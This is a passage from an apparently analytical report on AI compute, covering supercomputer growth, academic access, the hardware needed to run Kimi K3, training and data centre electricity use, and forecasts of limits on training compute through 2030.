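| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× | $200 million | $7 billion |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× | 13 MW | 300 MW |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× | | |

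Summit belongs to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and Colossus belongs to xAI. Cost and power doubled about once a year, and speed doubled every nine months.

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. A 50-fold increase from Summit to Colossus in just over six years is growth of only 1.9 times a year. Summit and a few other machines of 2017 and 2018 were far above the later trend line, and Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether they were that exceptional or the older data are too patchy.

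Hardware costs in this dataset grew more slowly than the training costs that Cottier and colleagues measured, which rose by a factor of 2.4 a year. Pilz and colleagues explain the difference partly by longer training runs, which use up more of a machine's value. This makes sense, since runs have become 1.4 times longer each year. Pilz and colleagues also mention growing staff costs, but these can't explain the difference because the 2.4 figure excludes staff.

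Throughout the period, companies' largest systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that developers need most of that capacity for other things.

Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. The leading government and university systems grew 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.7 times for those of companies. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 percent of the speed of Colossus. About 75 percent of the total computing power was in the United States and 15 percent was in China.

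The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's and few of Google's TPUs. It contains about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset probably understates industry's share.

Pilz and colleagues infer that the shift to industry may have been even larger than their data show. This doesn't follow if the data underrepresented private systems from the start. Suppose they were three times as likely to find a public system as a private one throughout the period. Companies would then have had about two thirds of the capacity in 2019 and over 90 percent in 2025. That is a smaller change in percentage points than the data show, but it leaves the public sector with an even smaller share today.

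Chip sales give a separate check on how concentrated computing power is. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Several of these companies rent their machines to anyone who can pay, so others can use compute they don't own.

### What academics can run

Universities mostly can't afford much computing power. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. Most had no budget for renting chips and relied on their university's own machines, where they could commonly use up to eight chips at a time. The survey was small, and AI hardware has changed since.

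The same team then measured what such hardware can do, with more encouraging results. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 chips. The team estimated that four newer chips could train it in 18 days with well-chosen settings.

Eight H100s provide far less compute than training a frontier model requires. Running for a year at 40 percent utilisation, they perform about 10²³ operations, a third of the training compute of GPT-3 and about one five-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

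Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, looked at how this gap affects what academics study. Teams without industry members have become rarer in the fields that need the most compute, especially in work on large general-purpose models. Academics increasingly build on open models that companies trained. The timing fits a shortage of compute as the cause, but better pay in industry could have had a similar effect. Besiroglu and colleagues worry most that fewer people outside the companies can examine influential models independently.

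However, many useful ideas needed surprisingly little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 techniques used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments of the papers that introduced them. The experiments for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and eight H100s could repeat them in an afternoon.

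Barnett asked whether legal limits on compute would slow such progress. About half of the techniques would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, which the same eight chips could supply in roughly a week.

Nine of the 36 techniques used negligible computation. Some techniques need almost no computation but a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides a model's training state among many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s because there was no other way to test it.

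These numbers are low estimates of the computation the research used. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and the first paper on a technique often doesn't test it at large scale, so someone else may have done the larger run that convinced developers to adopt it. Barnett also had to leave out everything that closed developers don't publish. Among techniques that needed a noticeable amount of computation, the amount required grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continues, the typical new technique in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which would keep eight H100s busy for ten years.

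A university group can still invent methods that end up in frontier models, but it will often need a company to test whether they work at that scale.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model covered so far, shows how limited "open" access can be. Anyone can download its parameters, subject to Moonshot AI's own licence. But at four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, and holding them in memory would take 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

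The real minimum is a little higher, because Moonshot AI stores only the experts in four bits. If the other 55 billion or so parameters take 16 bits each, and each group of 32 four-bit numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, the model takes up about 1.57 terabytes, which would fill 20 H100s. These chips normally come in servers of eight, so a laboratory would need three servers. That leaves about 350 gigabytes of memory for the text the model is working on and for anything a researcher wants to record.

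Epoch AI assumes a price of $26,000 for an H100 in 2025, so the 24 chips would cost about $620,000, or about $1 million with the usual markup for servers. Renting is more realistic. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the three servers cost $36 to $72 an hour, or $26,000 to $53,000 for a month of continuous use.

Moonshot AI recommends a much larger installation, a tightly linked group of 64 or more chips. Such a group can serve many users efficiently, which one research team may not need. Newer chips make the minimum easier to reach. Dell's hosted copy of Moonshot AI's model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible, and eight B300s together have 2.3 terabytes of memory.

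Sending questions to Moonshot AI's own service is far cheaper, at $15 per million output tokens. An experiment with 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $300, plus a little for the questions. But the researcher can't see or change what happens inside the model. Experiments on the model's internals can also take a lot of compute beyond what the model itself needs.

### Cheaper capability and shared machines

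A researcher who doesn't need the newest model has much better prospects. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. The estimates may differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running a whole benchmark, while Epoch AI refers to the price per token. A reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer if it writes many tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also note that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

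Training a model of a given quality also gets cheaper. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Together with better price-performance, this would reduce the cost about 4.5-fold a year. A model as good as GPT-4, which cost $40 million to train, would have cost roughly $450,000 three years later. This figure covers only the final run and assumes a team that already knows how to do it. Universities could then afford to train such a model, though it would still be expensive, and frontier models would have advanced in the meantime.

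Small open models give the fullest access to a model's internals. Epoch AI's 2025 review reports that the performance of frontier models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Anyone with a good graphics card can then record all of such a model's internal values, change them and rerun the experiment. But a small model that matches an older frontier model on benchmarks may work differently, so results from the small model may not apply to the large one.

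The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University with money from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open-weight models running on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program that reads or changes the model's internal activity at chosen points, sends it over the internet and gets the results back. Many people can share one copy of a model, so none of them has to buy 24 chips. The service can offer only models whose parameters are public and that fit on its machines, so researchers can't use it to study the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also isn't meant for training large models from scratch.

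For that kind of work, American academics can apply to the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation and its partners started as a pilot in January 2024. It provides time on public supercomputers and contributions from companies, such as cloud credits. In September 2025 the foundation invited proposals for an operations centre that would take the resource beyond the pilot stage. Applicants compete for awards, which can be enough to train a small model or run a large open one for a limited time.

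Even at full size, the resource would be small by industry standards. The federal task force that designed it proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years for all fields of research. OpenAI spent about twice that on research computing in 2024.

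## Measurements and estimates of electricity use

Electricity makes up only about 9 percent of the cost of training a frontier model, but developers can't always get enough of it in one place, and generating it causes environmental harm that often falls on other people. Figures for AI's electricity use can refer to different things. A training run's power draw, in megawatts, determines how large a grid connection it needs. Its total energy use, in gigawatt-hours, is its average power multiplied by its length, so a run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 gigawatt-hours. The electricity that all data centres use in a year, in terawatt-hours (thousands of gigawatt-hours), also covers inference, experiments and services unrelated to AI.

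Outsiders can't read a developer's electricity meters, so nearly all these figures are estimates. The main source on the power used by training runs is *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, wrote with Epoch AI. It bases its estimates on the peak power of the servers and data centres that developers used. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates the energy used by training runs from chip-hours. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates the total consumption of all data centres, including computing equipment, cooling and other infrastructure.

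### Power, time and efficiency

Training compute C equals the power P of the run, times its length t, times the number of operations η that it gets out of each joule of electricity:

$$C = P \times t \times \eta$$

In practice η is far below a chip's rated efficiency. EPRI puts the power of GPT-4's training cluster at 22 megawatts, and the leaked run length is 90 to 100 days, or about 8.2 million seconds. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which works out to about 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. The A100 chips it used are rated at 7.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, more than six times as much. The actual figure was lower because the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, and the rest of the servers and the cooling more than doubled the power needed per chip.

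The run would have used 50 gigawatt-hours if it had drawn EPRI's figure of 22 megawatts throughout. Morand and colleagues estimate 32.8 gigawatt-hours for the same number of chip-hours. EPRI's figure is equivalent to 880 watts per chip, slightly more than the maximum rating of an A100 server divided by its eight chips. Morand and colleagues count the chip's rated power and a share of the power used by the server's processors and memory, about 480 watts in total, and add 20 percent for the building. Servers seldom draw their maximum power for months, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

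### How fast the power of training runs grows

The same relation holds for growth rates. If compute grows 5 times a year, run length 1.4 times and energy efficiency 1.4 times, then power has to grow by a factor of

$$\frac{5}{1.4 \times 1.4} \approx 2.6$$

a year. The energy of a run grows even faster, by 5/1.4 or about 3.6 times a year, because spreading a run over more days reduces its power but not its energy.

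| Estimate | Compute | Run length | Efficiency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated above, for language models since 2020 | 5× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 2.6× |
| EPRI, worked example | 4× | 1.26× | 1.4× | 2.3× |
| EPRI, trend in estimated power, about 15 years | | | | 2.1× |
| EPRI, trend in estimated power, 2018–2025 | | | | 2.2× |
| EPRI, forecast to 2030 | 4.2× | 1.1–1.2× | 1.33–1.52× | 2.6× |

The calculated rate is higher than the observed 2.2 mainly because it uses the compute growth of language models. EPRI's trend covers frontier models of all kinds since 2018, and their compute grew 4.2 times a year. Using 4.2 in the formula instead of 5 gives power growth of 2.1 times a year, close to the trend. The observed rate is also within the uncertainty of the calculation. If the errors in the three growth rates are independent, their 90 percent intervals give a range of 2.0 to 3.2 times a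 year for power growth.

EPRI's forecast matches the calculated 2.6 by coincidence. EPRI assumes that compute will grow more slowly, but also that training runs will lengthen more slowly, because many already last around 100 days and developers don't want to fall behind competitors while waiting for longer runs to finish. EPRI warns that the growth rates of compute, run length and chip efficiency affect one another. If runs stop getting longer, developers may accept slower growth in compute instead of drawing more power. If chips become more efficient, developers might do more computation instead of saving power.

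Comparisons between individual models don't show which rate is right. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 in a data centre with a peak power of about 150 megawatts, nearly seven times EPRI's figure for GPT-4. Power grew by a factor of 2.7 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, but by 2.3 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, which came out five months after Grok 3.

Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training Grok 4 used a total of 310 gigawatt-hours, equivalent to 150 megawatts for 86 days. About 25,000 Americans use that much electricity in a year. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the run to a town of only 4,000 Americans, which makes sense if the comparison includes fuel for cars, heating and industry.

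The energy figure for Grok 4 doesn't fit its compute estimate very well. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 310 gigawatt-hours gives 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, which is 2.5 to 4 times the efficiency of the GPT-4 run, depending on the energy estimate used for GPT-4. But the H100 chip is only about 1.8 times as efficient as the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic. xAI may have used lower-precision arithmetic or achieved unusually high utilisation. Otherwise, the compute estimate is too high or the energy estimate is too low.

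### OpenAI's capacity and the largest site

A developer also needs power for experiments and for serving users. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total capacity over several years, and Epoch AI has converted the disclosures into computing power.

| End of year | Power, disclosed | H100-equivalents, estimated | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 520 |
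| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 920 |

OpenAI's electrical power rose 9.5-fold in two years and its computing power about 17-fold, which implies that its chips became 1.8 times as efficient, or 33 percent more efficient each year. The 33 percent reflects Nvidia's specifications and sales and isn't independent evidence about OpenAI's machines, because Epoch AI calculated the computing power from the electrical power. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year had the same mix as Nvidia's recent sales, then divides the added power among the types of chip according to how much each one draws. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s but draws 1.44 times the power of one, so the estimated computing power per megawatt rises as GB200s make up more of Nvidia's sales.

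Epoch AI also had to guess whether OpenAI meant the power used by the computing equipment alone or by whole buildings, including cooling. It assigns a 90 percent probability to the first reading, partly because the second would imply a surprisingly low total of just over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. So its expectations about computing power influenced how it read the power figures. Rounding adds uncertainty about growth, since power could have grown anywhere from 7.4-fold to 13-fold if the disclosures are accurate only to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts.

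Epoch AI separately estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the company's reported cloud spending and rental prices, getting 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later. Dividing these figures by the disclosed power gives about 840 and 860 per megawatt, an efficiency gain of only 2 percent, compared with 43 percent for the same year in the main estimate. However, the 2024 figure could be anywhere between 297,000 and 773,000, so this method is too imprecise to show which gain is more accurate.

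OpenAI's capacity is spread over many sites. The largest single AI data centre now operating is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates the data centre figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. They are the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

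Colossus 2 is the largest site by computing power. The Indiana site probably ranks lower on that measure because at the end of 2025 it ran on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3 times a year, about as fast as the power used by the largest training runs has grown.

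### Efficiency gains and the rebound argument

Morand and colleagues asked whether more efficient chips, better algorithms and cleaner electricity have reduced the environmental impact of training. They started with 897 notable models from Epoch AI's database and could estimate chip-hours for 234 of them, including 132 that process language or speech. For 131 models, they multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run. For the other 103, they divided training compute by the chip's peak speed and assumed 27 percent utilisation, a value fitted to models with both kinds of data. They also included the energy for cooling and the emissions and metals involved in making the hardware.

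Morand and colleagues found that energy use, emissions and metal use per training run all grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025, even though chips became much more efficient. Manufacturing accounts for nearly all the metal use and about 23 percent of a typical run's emissions. (The study's text gives around a third, but its table gives 23 percent as both the mean and the median.) Emissions from training still rose when they simulated electricity whose carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by 25 percent every year from 2019.

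Estimates for individual models can be far off. Morand and colleagues estimate that training BLOOM, an open language model, emitted 220 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while published estimates are 50 to 80 tonnes. Their figure differs because they made different assumptions about where the training took place and how clean the electricity was. Errors like this make little difference to a trend over twelve years, unless they grow steadily with time.

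Morand and colleagues think their results suggest a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes an activity cheaper and people do more of it, cancelling some or all of the energy saved. They show that training runs on more efficient chips use more energy. But newer chips are more efficient and newer models take more compute to train, so chip efficiency and training compute would rise together even if neither affected the other. To find a rebound, researchers would need to estimate how much compute developers would have used without the efficiency gains, for example by comparing similar developers who got the new chips at different times.

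Savings on electricity seem much too small to have caused the growth. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, each operation takes 29 percent less energy. With energy at 9 percent of the cost, that makes a run less than 3 percent cheaper, which is unlikely to lead a developer to do five times as much computation. A rebound from cheaper computing in general is more plausible. Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending. Cheaper chips may have encouraged some of that spending, but developers also spent more because larger models worked better and brought in more revenue.

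The argument is strongest when a developer can afford more chips but can't get more power. The developer then uses any gain in efficiency to do more computation, and saves no energy. Since developers have had trouble getting grid connections, this may describe recent years better than most of the period in the study.

Morand and colleagues measure software efficiency as training compute per parameter, which they expected to fall as algorithms improved. It stayed level or rose, which they interpret as developers using the gains to build larger models. But training compute for a dense model is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so compute per parameter is about 6D and shows only how much data the developer used. By this measure, Chinchilla is nearly five times less efficient than Gopher, although Chinchilla was the better model.

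The study gives good evidence that compute has grown faster than efficiency, but it can't show whether the 2025 runs would have used more or less energy if chips had stayed as they were in 2013.

### Energy per query

Some developers have instead published the energy needed to answer a single query, which has always been small. Total energy use could still be growing rapidly, because these figures don't account for the number of queries.

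| Request | Energy | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Gemini, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Google |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Sam Altman, OpenAI |
| Typical ChatGPT query | 0.3 Wh | Epoch AI |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh | Epoch AI |
| Standard request to an agent, chips only | 1.1 Wh | IEA |
| Query with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 Wh | Epoch AI |
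| Query with 75,000 words of input | 40 Wh | Epoch AI |
| Agent request with reasoning, chips only | 50 Wh | IEA |

Our World in Data, which collected most of these estimates, notes that Altman did not break down his estimate. The 0.6 watt-hour figure comes from Ostrovsky and is less than a microwave uses in ten seconds.

Google's number is a median, so half of all text prompts use more, and the median doesn't show how much more. Suppose 99 percent of requests take 0.24 watt-hours and 1 percent take 50. The median is still 0.24, but the average is 0.74, and the 1 percent use two thirds of the energy. The figure also excludes non-text requests, such as video, and the energy used to train the model. The IEA's figures for agents cover only the chips, which Epoch AI estimates use about 40 percent of the power in an AI data centre, so the full amounts may be more than twice as high.

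Here too, efficiency gains lower electricity demand while heavier use raises it. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. It also says that reasoning, agents and video can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text, and that their use is growing.

### All data centres

The IEA estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Its figure for 2025 is 485 terawatt-hours, 17 percent more, and it projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. Data centres' share of electricity use varies widely by place. According to Our World in Data, it is about 5 percent in the United States, over 20 percent in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

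AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 50 percent from 2024 and almost a third of the total for all data centres. This implies that they used roughly 103 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 25 percent of that year's total. Yet EPRI cites estimates by the IEA and the research organisation RAND that put AI's share in 2024 at 15 percent, which would be about 62 terawatt-hours. RAND's estimate covers servers with AI chips, while the 2025 figures cover whole data centres built mainly for AI. The IEA may also have revised its data. AI's share is therefore much less certain than the total.

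The total is disputed. S&P Global estimates 788 terawatt-hours for 2025. Cryptocurrency mining probably accounts for 150 to 200 of that, but the remainder is still 20 to 30 percent above the IEA's figure. Our World in Data points out that neither organisation explains its method in detail. S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it.

Simple chatbot queries can't account for much of AI's consumption. At 0.3 watt-hours per query, it would take 1.4 trillion queries a day, or about 170 for every person on Earth, to use 155 terawatt-hours in a year. Our World in Data concludes that inference probably uses more energy than training, because the Grok 4 run used only 0.2 percent of the 155 terawatt-hours. But that compares a single final run with everything else, including other companies' training runs and all the experiments behind them. Epoch AI estimates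 that in 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference, and that the worldwide split was roughly a third each for training, experiments and inference.

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. That is growth of about 25 percent a year, half the rate of 2025 and far slower than the growth in power for the largest training runs. According to Our World in Data, some critics consider the agency too conservative about AI. The IEA says that shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment have made faster growth less likely in the next few years, but that demand could exceed its projections after 2030.

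## Projections of how long training can outgrow hardware

Training compute can't outgrow chips, power and budgets forever. People have been predicting since at least 2020 when its growth would have to slow, and some of the dates they gave have passed. Newer forecasts depend mostly on how much developers will spend and how much of the world's chip supply they can get. In several of them, growth begins to slow between 2027 and the early 2030s.

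### Warnings that have come due

In 2020 Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that progress in deep learning was becoming infeasible because its compute requirements were growing faster than hardware was improving. They were right about the growth, but developers made up the difference by spending more money.

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) used Google's cloud prices to estimate the cost of continuing OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. The largest run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. They concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years and might have broken already.

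Training compute has grown more slowly than the trend Lohn and Musser examined, which was nearly 12 times a year. That trend predicted a run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2021, four times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. By July 2025 it would have reached about 900 times the estimate for Grok 4. Lohn and Musser correctly expected growth to slow gradually instead of stopping. But their argument was about the faster rate, and growth of 5 times a year takes much longer to reach the same limits.

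Their more specific estimates were less accurate. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, though they warned that this was probably too high. Nvidia, which dominates the market, reportedly shipped 3.76 million in 2023. They also called traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, when one of the largest training runs used 4,480 chips. GPT-4 later reportedly used about 25,000.

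An article in the magazine Asterisk described a stricter limit soon after GPT-4 came out. If memory bandwidth kept improving at its usual rate, and developers allowed the time spent moving data to double at most, training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Grok 4's estimated training compute is already 24 times GPT-4's. The calculation tracks the bandwidth of a single device, but adding chips also adds memory. The article itself listed several ways around the limit.

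### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year until the end of the decade. For each of four constraints, it projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much one developer could use, and calculated the largest training run this would allow.

| Constraint | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
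|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

If training compute keeps growing 4 times a year, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI judged this feasible because none of the four constraints it considered clearly rules it out. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

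Epoch AI's power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become 4 times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last 3 times as long. Together these assumptions reduce the required power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

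For data, Epoch AI used the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. The 6ND formula then becomes

$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2$$

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images, video and audio would add more data, and text written by AI models might too.

Latency matters because each batch of training examples changes the parameters, so the next batch can't start until the last one has finished. Larger batches help only up to a point. The limit set by latency is still distant. Even if the data centres were linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, each update would need only 110 milliseconds of communication. A 300-day run could then make about 240 million updates, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

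Most of the inputs that outsiders can check look better in late 2026 than Epoch AI assumed. The largest data centre already has over a gigawatt of computing equipment, the lower end of Epoch's range for 2030. If the capacity of the largest data centre keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5 gigawatts in autumn 2028. The energy efficiency of chips has improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, rather than the assumed 1.28. The run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Chipmakers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, it will pass 100 million in 2027.

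The supply of data looks like a tighter limit. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on over 200 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the indexed web has only enough text for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers could go back to training larger models on fewer tokens, but those models cost more to run.

The largest known run, Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, so the 2030 figure is 400 times higher.

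| Growth per year after Grok 4 | Date of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run |
|---|---|
| 5× | spring 2029 |
| 4× | late 2029 |
| 3× | around the end of 2030 |
| 2.5× | early 2032 |

Epoch AI's forecast could come true even if growth slows to 3x a year. If the Grok 4 estimate is three times too high, the forecast would require growth of about 4x a year.

The 2024 analysis left open whether anyone would pay for such a run. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still forecasts that growth will probably continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for why the trend could change are a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of the research.

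### When longer runs stop paying

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and this source may be nearly exhausted. A developer who wants to release a model on a given date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better algorithms and cheaper chips. Suppose the run keeps the methods and hardware it started with, and that these improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L that ends on date R then achieves

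$$\text{effective compute} \propto L \, e^{g(R - L)}$$

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3 times a year and price-performance 1.35 times, so

$$L = \frac{1}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} = 0.715 \text{ years}$$

The estimated limit on the length of a training run is 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. In a sample of 38 models, run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that pace it will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

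The best length for a training run depends most on the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved by a factor of 2 each year, the best length would be a year, and if they improved by a factor of 6, it would be less than six months. Epoch AI leaves growth in budgets out of this calculation because it thinks developers can add new chips during a run.

Runs may stop getting longer well before nine months, because extra time adds little effective compute near the formula's maximum. A 100-day run achieves 71 percent of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run that ends on the same day, and a six-month run achieves 94 percent. A developer might reasonably accept less effective compute to free its chips sooner.

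If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else makes up the difference, training compute will grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. To maintain the old rate, developers would have to add computing power faster.

### A rising share of the world's chips

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. As long as training runs get 1.4 times longer each year, a developer needs 3.6 times as much computing power for its largest run as it did the year before, so the run's share of the supply grows by about 40 percent a year. Once runs stop getting longer, the share has to double every year. At that rate, a run that began with 2 percent of the world's AI chips would need more than half of them within five years.

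The leading developers still have room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute for all purposes, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. Including Google's and Meta's AI laboratories, the share was probably still under half.

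These shares are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold were running. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Google and Meta also use many of their chips for other things, such as recommending videos and advertisements, and You's figure for how they divide them is a guess.

AI companies could quickly run out of room to grow faster than the world's supply of compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent of that supply and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five.

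Some evidence from 2026 fits this picture. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November finding that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their total investment by about 70 percent a year. Developers can also take over capacity from one another, as when Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. You thinks this competition for chips is the most likely reason that rental prices rose about 30 percent in 2026.

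When the leading developers have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. You calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require investment in AI hardware and data centres to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, he still expects progress to continue, because even a constant budget buys additional chips each year, and the chips keep improving.

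Compute growth could eventually become much slower than it has been recently. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* considers what happens when budgets rise only as fast as the economy. Compute would then take substantially longer to double than the roughly 20 months that were typical before deep learning.

### Spending for profit

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how much a developer should spend on training if it wants only to maximise profit. Their developer has no competitors. It chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of tokens T that it sells, and its profit is

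$$\pi = T\,\big(\omega f(q) - \delta T\big) - \frac{6ND + 2NT}{E}$$

The expression in brackets is the price of a token. It rises with the model's quality q and falls as the developer sells more, and the constants ω and δ set how strongly. E is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, so the last term is the cost of training and inference. Quality depends on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data:

$$q = \min(aN^{\alpha},\, bD^{\alpha})$$

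Here α is about 0.3, and a and b rise as algorithms improve.

The projection depends mainly on the function f, which describes how much more customers will pay for a better model. By default, Hao and Merrill use the logarithm, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. In their most generous version, the price rises in proportion to quality.

Under the default, the best model size and amount of data each grow at most in proportion to E. Training spending therefore does too, though better algorithms allow some further growth. If the developer has run out of data, cheaper hardware lowers the best amount to spend, because the same run costs less and there is no reason to do a larger one.

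Hao and Merrill then apply Epoch AI's growth rates to their model. Hardware efficiency grows 1.37 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, so the limit under the default is 1.37 × 3, or 4.11 times a year. Training compute grows 5 times a year, which they conclude is faster than is profitable. That rate fits their model only if the price rises almost in proportion to quality.

However, this comparison mixes units, because 4.11 is a limit on growth in dollars and 5 is growth in FLOP. Training spending grows by a factor of about 5/1.37, or 3.6, a year, which is below the limit.

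Their conclusion still seems to hold in their model, because the limit is much too loose. Setting the derivative of profit with respect to N to zero shows that, under the default, the best level of training spending satisfies

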